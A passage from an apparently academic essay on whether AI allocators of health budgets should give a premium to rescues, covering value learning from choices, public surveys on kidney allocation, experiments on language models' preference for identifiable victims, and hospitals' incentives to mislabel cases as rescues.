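The paper's preferred solution is to treat a policy as better for everyone only if it is better for everyone under every suitable set of descriptions. When the residents agreed in January, prevention was better for each of them described by name, but worse for "the resident who will need the treatment in June", and the allocator already knew that there would be exactly one such person. Under this solution, the ex ante Pareto principle did not require the allocator to choose prevention even in January.

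Steuwer reaches a similar view through an example about two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. They have different diseases but must receive the same treatment, and their doctor doesn't know who has which. Steuwer thinks she would be deceiving herself if she concluded that their interests coincide because each has an even chance of either disease. She knows that a treatment that suits one disease will fail the patient with the other. If the resident who will fall ill in June already has the disease in January, then on his view she has a full claim from the start, and there is no reversal to explain.

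It seems that the allocator must use its model's risk estimates for the ten people at risk. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that a decision-maker who knows a medicine will be bad for Bill cannot justify giving it to him by saying that his uninformed guardian approved. She also can't plead ignorance if she could easily have found out. Frick's exception for tests that cost too much doesn't help the officials, because once the model has calculated the risks, looking them up costs almost nothing. Whether to tell the ten is a separate question, which involves their privacy and whether they would want to know.

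The predictions also have to be reliable. If only 5 per cent of the people the model assigns a 20 per cent risk would die, each of the ten gains 1 QALY instead of 4, and the model has overstated how concentrated the risk is. Even two reliable models can disagree about individuals. One might use heart scans to identify ten people while the other uses family histories to identify a different ten, and both predictions of how many in each group will die could be accurate. A utilitarian can ignore the disagreement as long as the totals match, but an allocator that compares individual claims would have to combine the evidence or explain why one model counts for more.

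### When there is no fact to predict

No model could identify the people a programme would save if nothing yet determines who they are. Fleurbaey accepts that someone who believes in real chance would object to calling all risk ignorance, but he thinks that in most practical cases people lack the relevant facts. Even where chance is real, someone who knew the outcome would know more than we do now. He therefore sees no reason in either case to give people's uninformed preferences the last word.

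This difference is part of why Steuwer gives a person with a hidden heart defect a stronger claim than a possible victim of a random accident. The person with the defect accepts a policy without screening only because she doesn't know about her defect. If the danger is truly random, all the residents could know everything there is to know about themselves and still accept a small risk for a larger benefit, so nobody's agreement would depend on ignorance. He adds that the eventual victim of a random process had a real chance of escaping, like a young man in the Vietnam War draft lottery.

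This is a good reply to the argument from full information, but an allocator would find it hard to use. Suppose a model's predictions stop improving and it still gives all 10,000 people the same 1 in 4,000 risk. Who dies may depend on chance or on a gene that nobody has thought to measure. The model's records would look the same either way, so an auditor could not check whether the allocator had put people in the right category. An ex post evaluator doesn't need the categories, since she expects 2.5 people to die without the programme in both cases.

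## What an AI would learn from choices and from principles

An allocator can't work out how much a rescue should count from forecasts, however good they are. Somebody has to give it a value of w, or it has to infer one from what people do and say. The second approach is a form of value learning, which means inferring what an AI should pursue from human choices, statements or judgements. It is attractive because nobody has to settle the argument between Frick and the utilitarians first. Programmers give the AI a health service's past decisions, and it finds the w that explains them best.

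### One record of choices, two explanations

The usual tool is a model of noisy choice, which assumes that people tend to pick the option they value more but sometimes slip. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its expected value), where β measures how reliably choices follow value. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the better option. For the £1 million example, this gives:

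P(rescue) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(20w − 50)))

Suppose β is 0.1 and a society that has faced this choice many times has picked the rescue 80 per cent of the time. Then β(20w − 50) equals ln 4, or about 1.39, so 20w − 50 is about 13.9 and w is about 3.2. An AI that used this value of w would treat the patient every time, because under the model the other 20 per cent of decisions were mistakes.

β can't be worked out from the 80 per cent figure alone, so somebody has to assume it or estimate it from other choices. w would be 3.9 if β were 0.05 and 2.6 if β were 1. The average can also hide disagreement. If four officials in five always choose the rescue and the fifth never does, nobody is choosing by mistake, and perhaps nobody thinks that w is 3.2.

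A second explanation fits the same record. Suppose the officials believe that all QALYs count equally, but distress at the patient's situation affects their decisions as much as b extra QALYs would. The probability that they choose rescue is then 1/(1 + exp(−β(20 + b − 50))), which is 80 per cent when b is about 43.9. An AI that accepted this explanation would remove the bias, set w to 1 and fund prevention every time.

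More varied choices could distinguish these two models. Suppose a rescue worth 5 QALYs competes with prevention worth 40. If w is 3.2, the rescue scores 16, and society would choose it about 8 per cent of the time. With a fixed bias of 43.9, it scores about 49, and society would choose it about 71 per cent of the time. But if the records matched the first prediction, someone who believed that w = 1 could still argue that distress multiplies benefits instead of adding to them, so that each QALY from a rescue seems 3.2 times as large as it is. That model makes the same predictions as a genuine premium of 3.2 in every case.

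In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show how general this problem is. They describe a person by a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour anyway. The result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so collecting more choices would not help.

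Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some of the simplest are absurd. In a health service, one such explanation is that officials value nothing and treat patients by reflex. Another is that they value whatever they do, so they never make a mistake. A third is that they always choose what they want least. Each is barely longer than a description of the behaviour itself, whereas a realistic explanation also has to include which biases people have and how strong each one is.

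This part of the argument is less secure than the proof because it depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Such assumptions easily rule out the interpretation that a health service hates saving people. They help much less with the rescue premium, because Frick and Singer would disagree about whether it is a goal or a mistake.

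### Building a bias into the model

One approach is to state in advance how people go wrong. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for temptation in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. Their simulated agents move around a grid that has a vegetarian cafe and some donut shops. The agents discount the future hyperbolically, so they might take $100 now over $110 tomorrow but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. A naive agent sets out for the cafe, passes a donut shop and gives in, while a sophisticated agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

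In one set of three trips, the agent went to the donut shop twice and the cafe once. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers donuts. The model built by Evans and colleagues gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. They also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, then asked them to explain similar routes. People rated giving in to temptation or avoiding it as the best explanation.

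The same question arises about residents who prefer prevention in January but rescue the patient in June. If they gave in to temptation, their January preference shows what they value. But an ex ante contractualist would make the same reversal without weakness of will. The donut model treats such reversals as a bias because its designers decided that changing one's mind as a reward gets closer is a mistake. That is easy to accept for donuts, but applying it to the residents would assume, without argument, that their reversal was a mistake.

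Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any list of biases depends on the current state of psychology. If the list omits distress at visible victims, the model will count the effect of that distress as part of what people value. A list can also include too much. A programmer who subtracted the identifiable victim effect as psychologists measured it in 2006 would have corrected for something that a later replication did not find, and might have removed a real value.

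### What the records leave out

Records of past rescues have other faults as data. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) distinguish empirical alignment, which aims at observed human behaviour, from prescriptive alignment, which aims at axioms stated in advance. They argue against training an AI on observed behaviour before deployment, largely because many statistical biases do not shrink as the sample grows.

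Selection is one example. A health service's files cover the patients who applied for treatment, but probably not the prevention programmes that nobody proposed. Omitted variables are another example. Suppose, as before, that publicity doubles the weight of a rescue and imminence multiplies it by 1.5. If almost every imminent death was also in the news, and the files don't record publicity, the AI will infer that imminence alone multiplies the weight by 3. More files of the same kind would make the AI more confident in this estimate without correcting it.

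Rodemann and colleagues prefer axioms because they think people are reasonably good at defining rational ones and rather bad at acting on them. This is plausible for a rule such as treating identical cases alike. It is less helpful for choosing w, since a utilitarian and a contractualist can both state their axioms clearly but disagree about which to accept. Even standards of rationality are contested. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about risk, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Writing w into the rules would protect it from faulty records, but somebody would still have to choose its value.

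Kazeev and Phan complain that people's behaviour often undermines what they say they value. People say they want accurate information, yet they spread false stories faster than true ones. They say they value well-being, then watch videos late into the night. An AI that learned from these choices would help sustain habits that people say they want to escape.

People's stated views on rescue are mixed, since most of NICE's Citizens Council wanted exceptions in some cases. Rescue spending therefore doesn't fit this pattern well, because people would have to say that a health service should save as many lives as it can and then demand last-chance operations anyway. Replacing revealed preferences with stated values would not automatically lower w to 1, though it might change which patients qualify, because the Council's criteria did not include identifiability.

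### Six things an AI could follow

Behaviour is only one possible target. Gabriel lists six, which would lead an allocator to look for w in different places.

| Target | What the AI does | In the £1 million example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What someone tells it to do | Uses w = 30 if the minister types 30 when she means 3 |
| Expressed intentions | What the person meant | Notices the likely slip and uses 3, or asks |
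| Revealed preferences | What behaviour shows people prefer | Infers a w of about 3.2 from past decisions |
| Informed preferences | What people would want if they were rational and informed | Works out whether they would still choose the rescue if they understood its cost |
| Interests | What is best for people, objectively speaking | Funds prevention, if it adds up everyone's QALYs |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Applies the principle about rescues that the society accepts |

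Gabriel points out that revealed preferences are least informative about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies, where a rescue premium matters most. Preferences also adapt to circumstances. If people in a poor district seldom apply for expensive treatment because they expect a refusal, an AI that learned from their applications would underestimate how much they want it.

Informed preferences leave out choices that rest on errors. If an official picked the rescue because she thought it would save more lives than prevention, she would change her mind once she saw the figures, but an official who already knew them would not. An AI that aims at informed preferences therefore has to decide which choices to correct, rather than just report what people chose. Gabriel adds that a fully informed person could still have any goal, including a harmful one.

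Prevention produces 50 QALYs instead of 20, but this larger total favours prevention only if different people's interests should be added up. Contractualists refuse to add them up, and an account of what is good for each person doesn't settle whether they are right.

Gabriel favours values, which he would express as principles. Who may authorize a principle is a separate question, but somebody must first find out which principles people would accept.

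### What people would accept on reflection

The most ambitious proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2004. An AI that used it would aim at what humanity would collectively want if people were more rational, more knowledgeable and more united. For rescue, it would have to predict whether people would keep the premium after they had understood all the arguments. Kazeev and Phan object that this still treats what people would want as the standard of correctness, and that it requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation. Nobody could check a public allocator's prediction, either. If the AI reported that an idealized public would choose w = 1, people couldn't tell whether it had predicted this or simply preferred w = 1 itself.

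People can use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, themselves. They compare their principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise both until they fit. Suppose a woman thinks that the health service should treat the patient because the patient is close to death. She then considers a version in which prevention would save 2,500 people, decides that this is too many to give up, and limits her principle to cases where prevention would save fewer than a certain number. Next she considers a man who is just as close to death from a heart defect that nobody has found. She has to give his life the same extra weight, find a relevant difference between the two patients, or stop giving extra weight to people close to death.

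Armstrong and Mindermann describe proposals of this kind as underdefined and disputed. Two careful people could start with the same judgements, give up different ones and end at w = 1 and w = 3. But they could at least explain which judgements they had given up and why, so other people could see where they disagreed. A figure of 3.2 that an AI has fitted to past decisions comes with no such explanation.

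### Asking about one project or two

The principle people accept may also depend on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values.

A survey could ask separately whether a health service should treat a patient who will otherwise die within weeks, and whether it should lower a 1 in 4,000 risk for 10,000 people. The first question is easy to answer because everyone understands what happens to the patient, but a 1 in 4,000 risk is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Respondents might strongly support the treatment, mildly support prevention, and endorse a principle that nobody close to death should go without help. If they saw both projects side by side, with 20 QALYs for the treatment and 50 for prevention, many might endorse saving as many years of life as possible.

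The answer people give when they compare options side by side seems the better guide for an allocator that divides a budget, because people should know what a principle requires giving up before they are counted as endorsing it. Someone who approves of the treatment without hearing what it displaces has not considered the choice the allocator faces.

However, a side-by-side question can favor a moral theory. Showing 20 QALYs next to 50 encourages people to compare totals, as a utilitarian would. A contractualist would show the patient's 20 QALYs next to the 0.005 that each person in the prevention group stands to gain. Both comparisons are accurate, but they would probably get different answers. A fair survey would show people both, in varying order, and treat a principle as endorsed only if most of them kept it under each. Otherwise, their answers would show only that the wording had influenced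 them.

### Letting the public set an algorithm's weights

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a working example of learning from stated judgements. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm selects the swaps. Several sets of swaps may produce the same number of transplants, so the researchers used public judgements to choose between them.

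The researchers began by asking 100 people which facts about patients an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. Age came first, with 80 people saying it should count and 10 saying it should not, though the instructions had mentioned age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. They then combined these three factors into eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. A second group of 289 people each chose one patient from every possible pair, of which there were 28, making 8,092 choices.

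The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which patient i is chosen over patient j with probability pᵢ/(pᵢ + pⱼ). This is equivalent to the noisy-choice model, with each score equal to the exponential of β times the patient's value. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, the same patient with cancer in remission scored 0.24, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

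These scores mean that a participant would pick the first patient over the second about 81 per cent of the time. As Freedman and colleagues point out, they do not mean that saving the first is more than four times as important as saving the second. The same caution applies to the w of 3.2. If everyone always chose the rescue but thought it only very slightly better than prevention, w would be only just above 2.5. How often people choose an option doesn't show how strongly they prefer it unless one assumes a value for β.

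The algorithm first found the largest possible number of transplants and used the scores only to break ties. Nobody in the survey had said whether two patients of one kind should come before three of another, so the researchers thought it inappropriate to use the scores to make that choice. In simulations, the standard and modified algorithms both matched about 62 per cent of patients overall, but the modified one matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. The change mainly affected patients and donors whose blood types made them hard to match.

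When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal ones in the same order, the results hardly changed. The exact size of a rescue premium matters much more, because the allocator funds prevention at w = 2.4 and treats the patient at w = 2.6. An allocator that copied the kidney design would favour rescues only to break ties in QALYs, so it would never set w above 1. To justify a higher w, researchers would have to ask how many people or QALYs the public would give up for a rescue, which the kidney survey left out.

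Freedman and colleagues presented the study as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights on real patients. They recruited participants online but thought a real exchange should involve patients, donors and surgeons, with experts explaining the medical facts.

### How stable the answers are

Surveys about who should get a kidney usually ask people only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some of the same comparisons in up to ten sessions over two weeks. People changed their own answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time on comparisons that divided the public. Where nearly everyone agreed about which patient should get the kidney, answers were about 99 per cent stable in the second study.

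In one comparison, people were divided over whether to favour a patient who would gain 20 years of life or one who would gain 10 but had waited longer, had an elderly dependant and was not obese. About 53 per cent of answers favoured the second patient. People seem quite willing to give up years of life for other considerations, but their answers are least steady in the cases where that willingness affects the choice.

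Slips in people's answers can be enough to distort an estimate of w. Suppose every answer has a 15 per cent chance of being the opposite of what the person usually says. If 80 per cent of answers favoured rescue, about 93 per cent of people would usually favour it.

But some of the changes may be changes of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to the same case between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, more often when it involved more trade-offs. Models fitted to the same person's decisions in different sessions also agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. An AI should probably follow their later answers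 if they had worked out what mattered and their earlier ones if they were tired, but it couldn't tell which from the choices alone.

A single weight may also be the wrong way to describe how someone decides. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about kidney allocation. Ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules, four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements. Suppose an official gives priority only to patients with less than three months to live. A model that adds a little weight for each month closer to death would treat patients with two and four months left almost alike, although the official would give priority only to the first.

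### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI should not aim to match preferences at all. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and may have no way to weigh some of those values against each other. An official might think that abandoning the patient and letting more people die are both terrible, in ways she cannot compare. If she has to decide, she will, and a model will still fit a w to her decision, but that w would not describe anything she believes.

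They would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its social role, and everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those standards. An allocator's standards would describe how a good steward of a health budget treats people in danger. If a citizen accepted Orr and Wolff's division of labour between planners and rescuers, an AI that learned a single w from her opinions about both roles would probably get both wrong.

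This is a better account of what to ask people, but their answers would still be hard to measure. Stakeholders might agree that the allocator should give "due priority" to people in danger, but the AI would still have to choose between 20 QALYs for the patient and 50 for everyone else. To make the standard precise, somebody would have to ask people about specific cases, and their answers could depend on how the questions were worded and the day they were asked.

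### Data that would separate a value from a bias

Any test for bias needs an assumption about what counts as one. A reasonable assumption is that an influence on a choice is a bias if the person would not want it to count once she knew about it and understood its downsides. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. A utilitarian can reject it, because she thinks a premium is a mistake even if everybody endorses it, but it makes evidence relevant to whether an influence is a bias.

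Researchers could begin by asking people to divide a fixed budget in pairs of cases that differ in only one feature. Suppose 80 per cent choose the rescue when a television crew is present and 65 per cent when it is not, with β still at 0.1. Without the cameras, w falls from 3.2 to 2.8, so an AI that removed the effect of publicity would still treat the patient. If only 40 per cent chose the rescue without the cameras, w would be 2.3 and the AI would fund prevention. Similar pairs could test the effects of identifiability, imminence and concentration of risk.

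People would also need to see what they would give up with each choice, and answer again some weeks later. Asking them to confirm an answer immediately is not enough. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues required participants to confirm each choice. Participants went back to change fewer than 2 per cent of their answers to the repeated cases, but they often chose differently on divisive ones on another day. If support for the rescue disappeared once people understood that prevention would save about 1.5 more lives, it probably rested on a misunderstanding. Support that survived this, and the case against the rescue, would be better evidence that it reflected a value.

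Keswani and colleagues studied the repeated sessions and concluded that choices alone cannot explain why people change their answers, and that researchers also need data about reasons. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but researchers can test those reasons against new cases. If someone cites prognosis as her reason but gives lower priority to patients with the same prognosis and no publicity, researchers can show her the difference and ask whether she wants an AI to copy it.

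Even people who passed all these tests could disagree. If half settled on w = 1 and half on w = 5, an AI that averaged the two would use w = 3, which none of them endorsed.

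## What current language models do with rescue cases

Instead of questioning people, an organisation could give a language model the applications and the budget and ask who should get the money. Unlike a program that ranks projects by a formula, a language model need not contain a w. Its answers depend on the text it learned from, the training its developer added later and the wording of the request, so they may favour a rescue or count against one even though nobody has chosen a value for w.

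*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan 2026) reports ten experiments on this question, with 51,955 usable answers collected from 16 models by nine developers in March and April 2026. The basic experiment copies the study with Rokia, except that the $5 is imaginary and a model's "gift" is the whole number of dollars it names. Some prompts describe Rokia or another named child, and the others give statistics about hunger in Africa.

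### Differences between models

Across all the models, the average gift was $4.06 for a named child and $3.79 after the models saw the statistics. Raiyan reports this gap as a Cohen's d of 0.223, meaning the difference between the two averages was 0.223 times the typical spread of the answers. Few individual models were close to that, as a selection of them shows.

| Model | Gift to named child | Gift after statistics | d |
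|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 |

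A sizeable d can come from a small difference in money. Claude Opus 4.6's d of −0.30 reflects a difference of five cents, because its answers hardly varied, and the result was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller tuned Llama model gave the full $5 every time, so the test could not have revealed a preference in either. Kimi K2.5's top ranking is based on 35 answers, whereas most models gave 130.

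The main evidence about training comes from two versions of the large Llama model. The base version has only learned to predict text, while the other was then instruction-tuned to respond helpfully to requests. d rose from 0.47 in the base version to 1.38 in the tuned one, mostly because the tuned model's answers varied much less. The gap in dollars grew only from 86 cents to 99 cents. Raiyan thinks that training on human approval amplifies the effect, because people reward answers that sound sympathetic, but the two versions may also differ in their data and in other parts of their training. The smaller Llama pair doesn't resolve this, because the tuned version always gave $5 and the base version often failed to answer in the required form.

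Training a model to reason may make it favor named victims less. DeepSeek V3 gave a named child 71 cents more, while R1, the same company's reasoning model, gave 30 cents less. Raiyan reads results like R1's as a utilitarian preference, but the prompts don't say that a dollar does more good in one case than in the other. A model that really used a w of 0.7 would replace the old mistake with a new one. In the £1 million example, it would count the patient's 20 QALYs as 14 and turn her down even if prevention produced only 15.

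For some models, the result reversed when Raiyan changed the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, GPT-5.2 gave a named child 40 cents more, and at 0.7 it gave a dollar less. GPT-OSS-120B moved in the opposite direction, from 40 cents less to $2.20 more. These reversals may be partly luck. Nearly all the average gifts in Raiyan's appendix are exact multiples of 20 cents. Each appeal had five wordings, so we would expect this pattern if a model almost always repeated its answer to the same wording. In that case each average rests on about five separate answers, however many times Raiyan asked, and changing a few of them could reverse the result.

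The paper, a single-author preprint, is also inconsistent about how models compare with people. Its abstract describes the pooled effect in models as about twice the human one, but its conclusion calls the two comparable. The first claim is based on a human effect of d = 0.10 for a single victim. But Lee and Feeley's .10 was a correlation, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2, so the effects in models and people would be roughly equal. The pooled figure may itself be too high, since the averages in the appendix for the same 3,726 answers imply a d of about 0.13. However, Maier and colleagues' corrected human figure is close to zero, which would make the effect larger in models than in people.

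### Instructions that widen or close the gap

Raiyan found that telling models to reason step by step strengthened their preference for a named child. Without the instruction, models gave the named child 17 cents more (d = 0.15). With it, the gap grew to 42 cents (d = 0.41), almost entirely because gifts to the named child rose. This is surprising because the instruction told the models to consider how many people the money could help and how to use it most effectively, and because arithmetic problems weakened the emotional preference in people who read about Rokia. Raiyan suggests that each sympathetic sentence makes another one more likely, but did not examine the models' reasoning to check.

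A utilitarian version of the instruction, which told the models to think about lives saved per dollar and total welfare, worked better. The remaining gap was 8 cents in favour of the statistics and was not significant. Gifts rose in both cases, by 15 cents for a named child and 40 cents after the statistics. Raiyan recommends building an instruction like this into any system that allocates resources. This suits someone who has already decided that w should be 1, but not a health service that has yet to decide.

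Warning the models about the bias did not remove it, and one warning made it larger. When asked, the models correctly described the identifiable victim effect 94.5 per cent of the time. Yet after reading the lesson that Small and colleagues had given their participants, they donated as much as before to named children and 18 cents less when shown statistics, which widened the gap from 36 cents to 54. This is nearly the reverse of the human result, in which the lesson lowered gifts only to Rokia, the named child, though Raiyan presents it as a close match. Another prompt told the models that favouring identifiable victims is irrational and that they should be consistent, but the effect was still d = 0.27.

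Earlier parts of a conversation can also affect how much models give. Models that had just described their feelings about words such as "baby" gave a named child $3.35 on average, compared with $2.84 for models that had just done arithmetic. The earlier task made little difference to gifts when the models read statistics instead. An official who reviewed applications in one long conversation might therefore get a different answer about a patient depending on what the model had read before her file.

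### What the models respond to

In the experiment closest to a budget decision, models saw appeals for Rokia and for a general food-crisis fund side by side. They gave Rokia $2.47 on average and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. That $1.19 gap is much larger than the 16-cent gap when models saw one appeal at a time, which is hard to reconcile with Raiyan's conclusion elsewhere in the paper that comparing the options roughly halves the effect.

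Even this is only a weak helping effect in Erlandsson's terms, not a rescue exception as defined here, because the prompt gave no reason to think the fund would do more good per dollar. A model that gave Rokia two-thirds of its donation might switch to the fund if told the fund would save two and a half times as many children. The $5 also costs the model nothing, so the amounts may reflect the generous-sounding answers typical of such surveys more than a settled way of ranking claims for help.

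The results suggest that a name alone has little influence. When Raiyan added details about a child one at a time, stating her age raised gifts by 38 cents. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered them, and only a full life story brought them back up. A full description raised gifts by 26 cents for one child and 46 cents for a group of eight, whereas Kogut and Ritov's participants hardly changed their gifts when a group's members were identified. With full descriptions, the models gave about $3.60 whether the money was for one child or for eight.

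The widest gap appeared in an experiment about nationality, where appeals for named children received $1.00 to $1.20 more than appeals based on statistics. But the appeals for named children described a dangerously underweight child whose life was at risk, while the statistics covered poverty rates and treatable illnesses, so severity and imminence could explain much of the gap. Among the named children, an American received 28 cents more than a Malian, largely because one model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the American $4.53 and the Malian $2.76.

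### Other tests of models as allocators

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models divide work among 12 smaller language models. In each of 63 simulations, the allocator assigned 50 questions one at a time and saw how recent recipients had done. Giving most of the questions to the best recipients produces more correct answers for the computing used, while spreading them out is more equal. The researchers scored equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a perfectly equal division scores 1.

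The 20 models scored between 0.415 (GPT-5-High) and 0.637 (Kimi K2) for equality, while assigning tasks at random scored 0.817. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models lean strongly towards utilitarianism. "Utilitarianism" seems the wrong word, because the study measures a recipient's welfare by the number of tasks it gets, and moving a task from one recipient to another doesn't change the total. The models also weren't good at maximizing output. The best model scored 69 for efficiency, while a simple rule that favoured recipients with the best record scored 122. GPT-5-High had the least equal division and the second-lowest efficiency. The researchers think that models like it relied too heavily on recipients' initial ratings and too little on their results.

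The models' priorities also shifted easily. Offering a reward for equality or threatening a penalty for inequality raised the equality score by 0.08 on average but somewhat reduced efficiency. Limiting DeepSeek V3 to one sentence of explanation lowered its score from 0.59 to 0.45. With less reasoning, the model gave more weight to output, which roughly fits Raiyan's finding that ordinary step-by-step reasoning favoured the single child. But the tasks are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence.

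*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) comes closer to a charity's work, testing 14 models on 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. In one task, the models divide $10,000 among two, four or five people. When the requests differed only in names that signalled race, the typical model divided the money equally every time. When they also described different situations, it did so 2 per cent of the time, and the average gap between White claimants and others grew from $36 to $121. The models may have been responding to signs of a test, or they may have treated otherwise identical requests alike. Either way, a test with cases that differ only in names can miss a preference that affects ordinary decisions.

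The stated cause of someone's need mattered far more. People whose hardship had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had caused their own, for example by quitting a job. People who had caused their own hardship received $691 more than people with a stigmatized problem such as drinking. People with such a problem received $795 more if they had started treatment. Lukk notes that surveys of the public find the same order of sympathy, and doubts that models should copy it.

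That study shows that a model can apply a premium for something other than the five features of rescue. The patient in the £1 million example might lose her treatment because her file mentioned alcohol, even if the treatment would still give her 20 QALYs. The study does not compare identified with statistical people, because every claimant in it had a name.

Newer models do not seem to match human judgement more closely. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 150 people and seven models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. Each participant played one of four pirates dividing a treasure and had to say whether they would accept their share or swap it. The models gave the same answer as the matched person 55 to 67 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6-Terra did so 61 per cent of the time, less often than Phi-4, a much smaller model. Agreement was generally highest where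 people also agreed with one another.

When a swap would benefit both pirates, every model accepted it more than 80 per cent of the time, while people accepted it less than half the time. Most models never accepted a swap that made them worse off and another pirate better off, though a substantial proportion of people did. The question also influenced which standard of fairness a model used. The models whose reasoning Han and colleagues examined often judged whether a share was acceptable by comparing it with an equal share or with what the others had, but they judged swaps mostly by what they would gain.

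Han and colleagues also trained two models further on the human answers. One improved mainly by repeating the most common answer, and the other became much less accurate on questions about swaps. Training an allocator on a few hundred survey responses may therefore fail to teach it the public's view of rescue, since a minority view could disappear altogether. The study left out need, so it can't show how a model would treat a dying patient.

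*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gave 11 models dilemmas about care for people with rare diseases. All of them put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics, usually in the sense of equal distribution and less often in the sense of giving more to those with greater need. A model that favors equal distribution might reject NICE's higher limits for very rare diseases, but it would do so to keep shares equal, not to maximize welfare. It might also reject the prevention programme if the programme's benefits were very uneven.

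### Exceptions that nobody chose

None of these experiments measured w, because none required a model to choose between a rescue and a prevention programme that would do a stated amount more good. Researchers could measure it by keeping the patient's benefit at 20 QALYs and gradually raising the benefit from prevention. A model that switched to prevention at 50 QALYs would have a w of 2.5. The researchers could then repeat the test without the patient's name, with a later date of death, or with different instructions. If the switching point moved from 30 QALYs to 80 when only the instructions changed, w would range from 1.5 to 4, so no single value would describe the model.

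Raiyan describes models' preference for named children as inherited from human writing. This is plausible, but much of the writing about charity consists of appeals that tell one child's story to raise money, rather than records of how people give. A model could learn that pattern even if the stories made little difference to donors, which would explain how models can show a preference that a careful replication failed to find in people. Models now write such appeals too, and in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) these attracted slightly more than half of the money participants donated, so future models may also learn from them.

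Inheritance can't be the whole explanation, since two models from one company can have opposite preferences. A health service might replace DeepSeek V3 with R1 because R1 makes better forecasts, or ask for step-by-step reasoning so that auditors can follow the model's decisions. Either change could alter which patients get treatment, even though nobody had decided that dying patients should count for more or less. Writing "use w = 3" into the prompt might not prevent this. The models in Raiyan's experiments could nearly always explain the identifiable victim effect, but explaining it did not change what they gave the named child.

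## How predictable exceptions can be exploited

Once people know that an allocator pays more for rescues, some will try to make ordinary cases look like rescues. Suppose a health service normally pays up to £20,000 per QALY, so a hospital can charge up to £400,000 for a treatment that gives a patient 20 QALYs. If the service counts the same treatment as a rescue and sets w at 2.5, the hospital can charge up to £1 million, which is £600,000 more for the same benefit to the patient.

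A hospital that cared only about money would mislabel a case whenever

(1 − q) × 600,000 − qF > c

Here q is the chance that the service catches the hospital, F is the penalty, and c is the cost of making the case look like a rescue. A hospital that gets caught still receives the ordinary £400,000. If c is zero and the service catches one false rescue in ten, the service needs a penalty of £5.4 million to deter false claims. If it catches half, £600,000 is enough. The incentive to mislabel also grows with the premium, because the rescue label is worth (w − 1) × £400,000.

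Each false rescue costs the service £600,000, which would have bought 30 QALYs of prevention. A hundred genuine rescues a year already deprive each of a million residents of about 26 hours of healthy life. Fifty false rescues would add 13 hours to that loss and bring little extra reassurance, since those patients would have had their treatment anyway.

### Labels, prices and neglect

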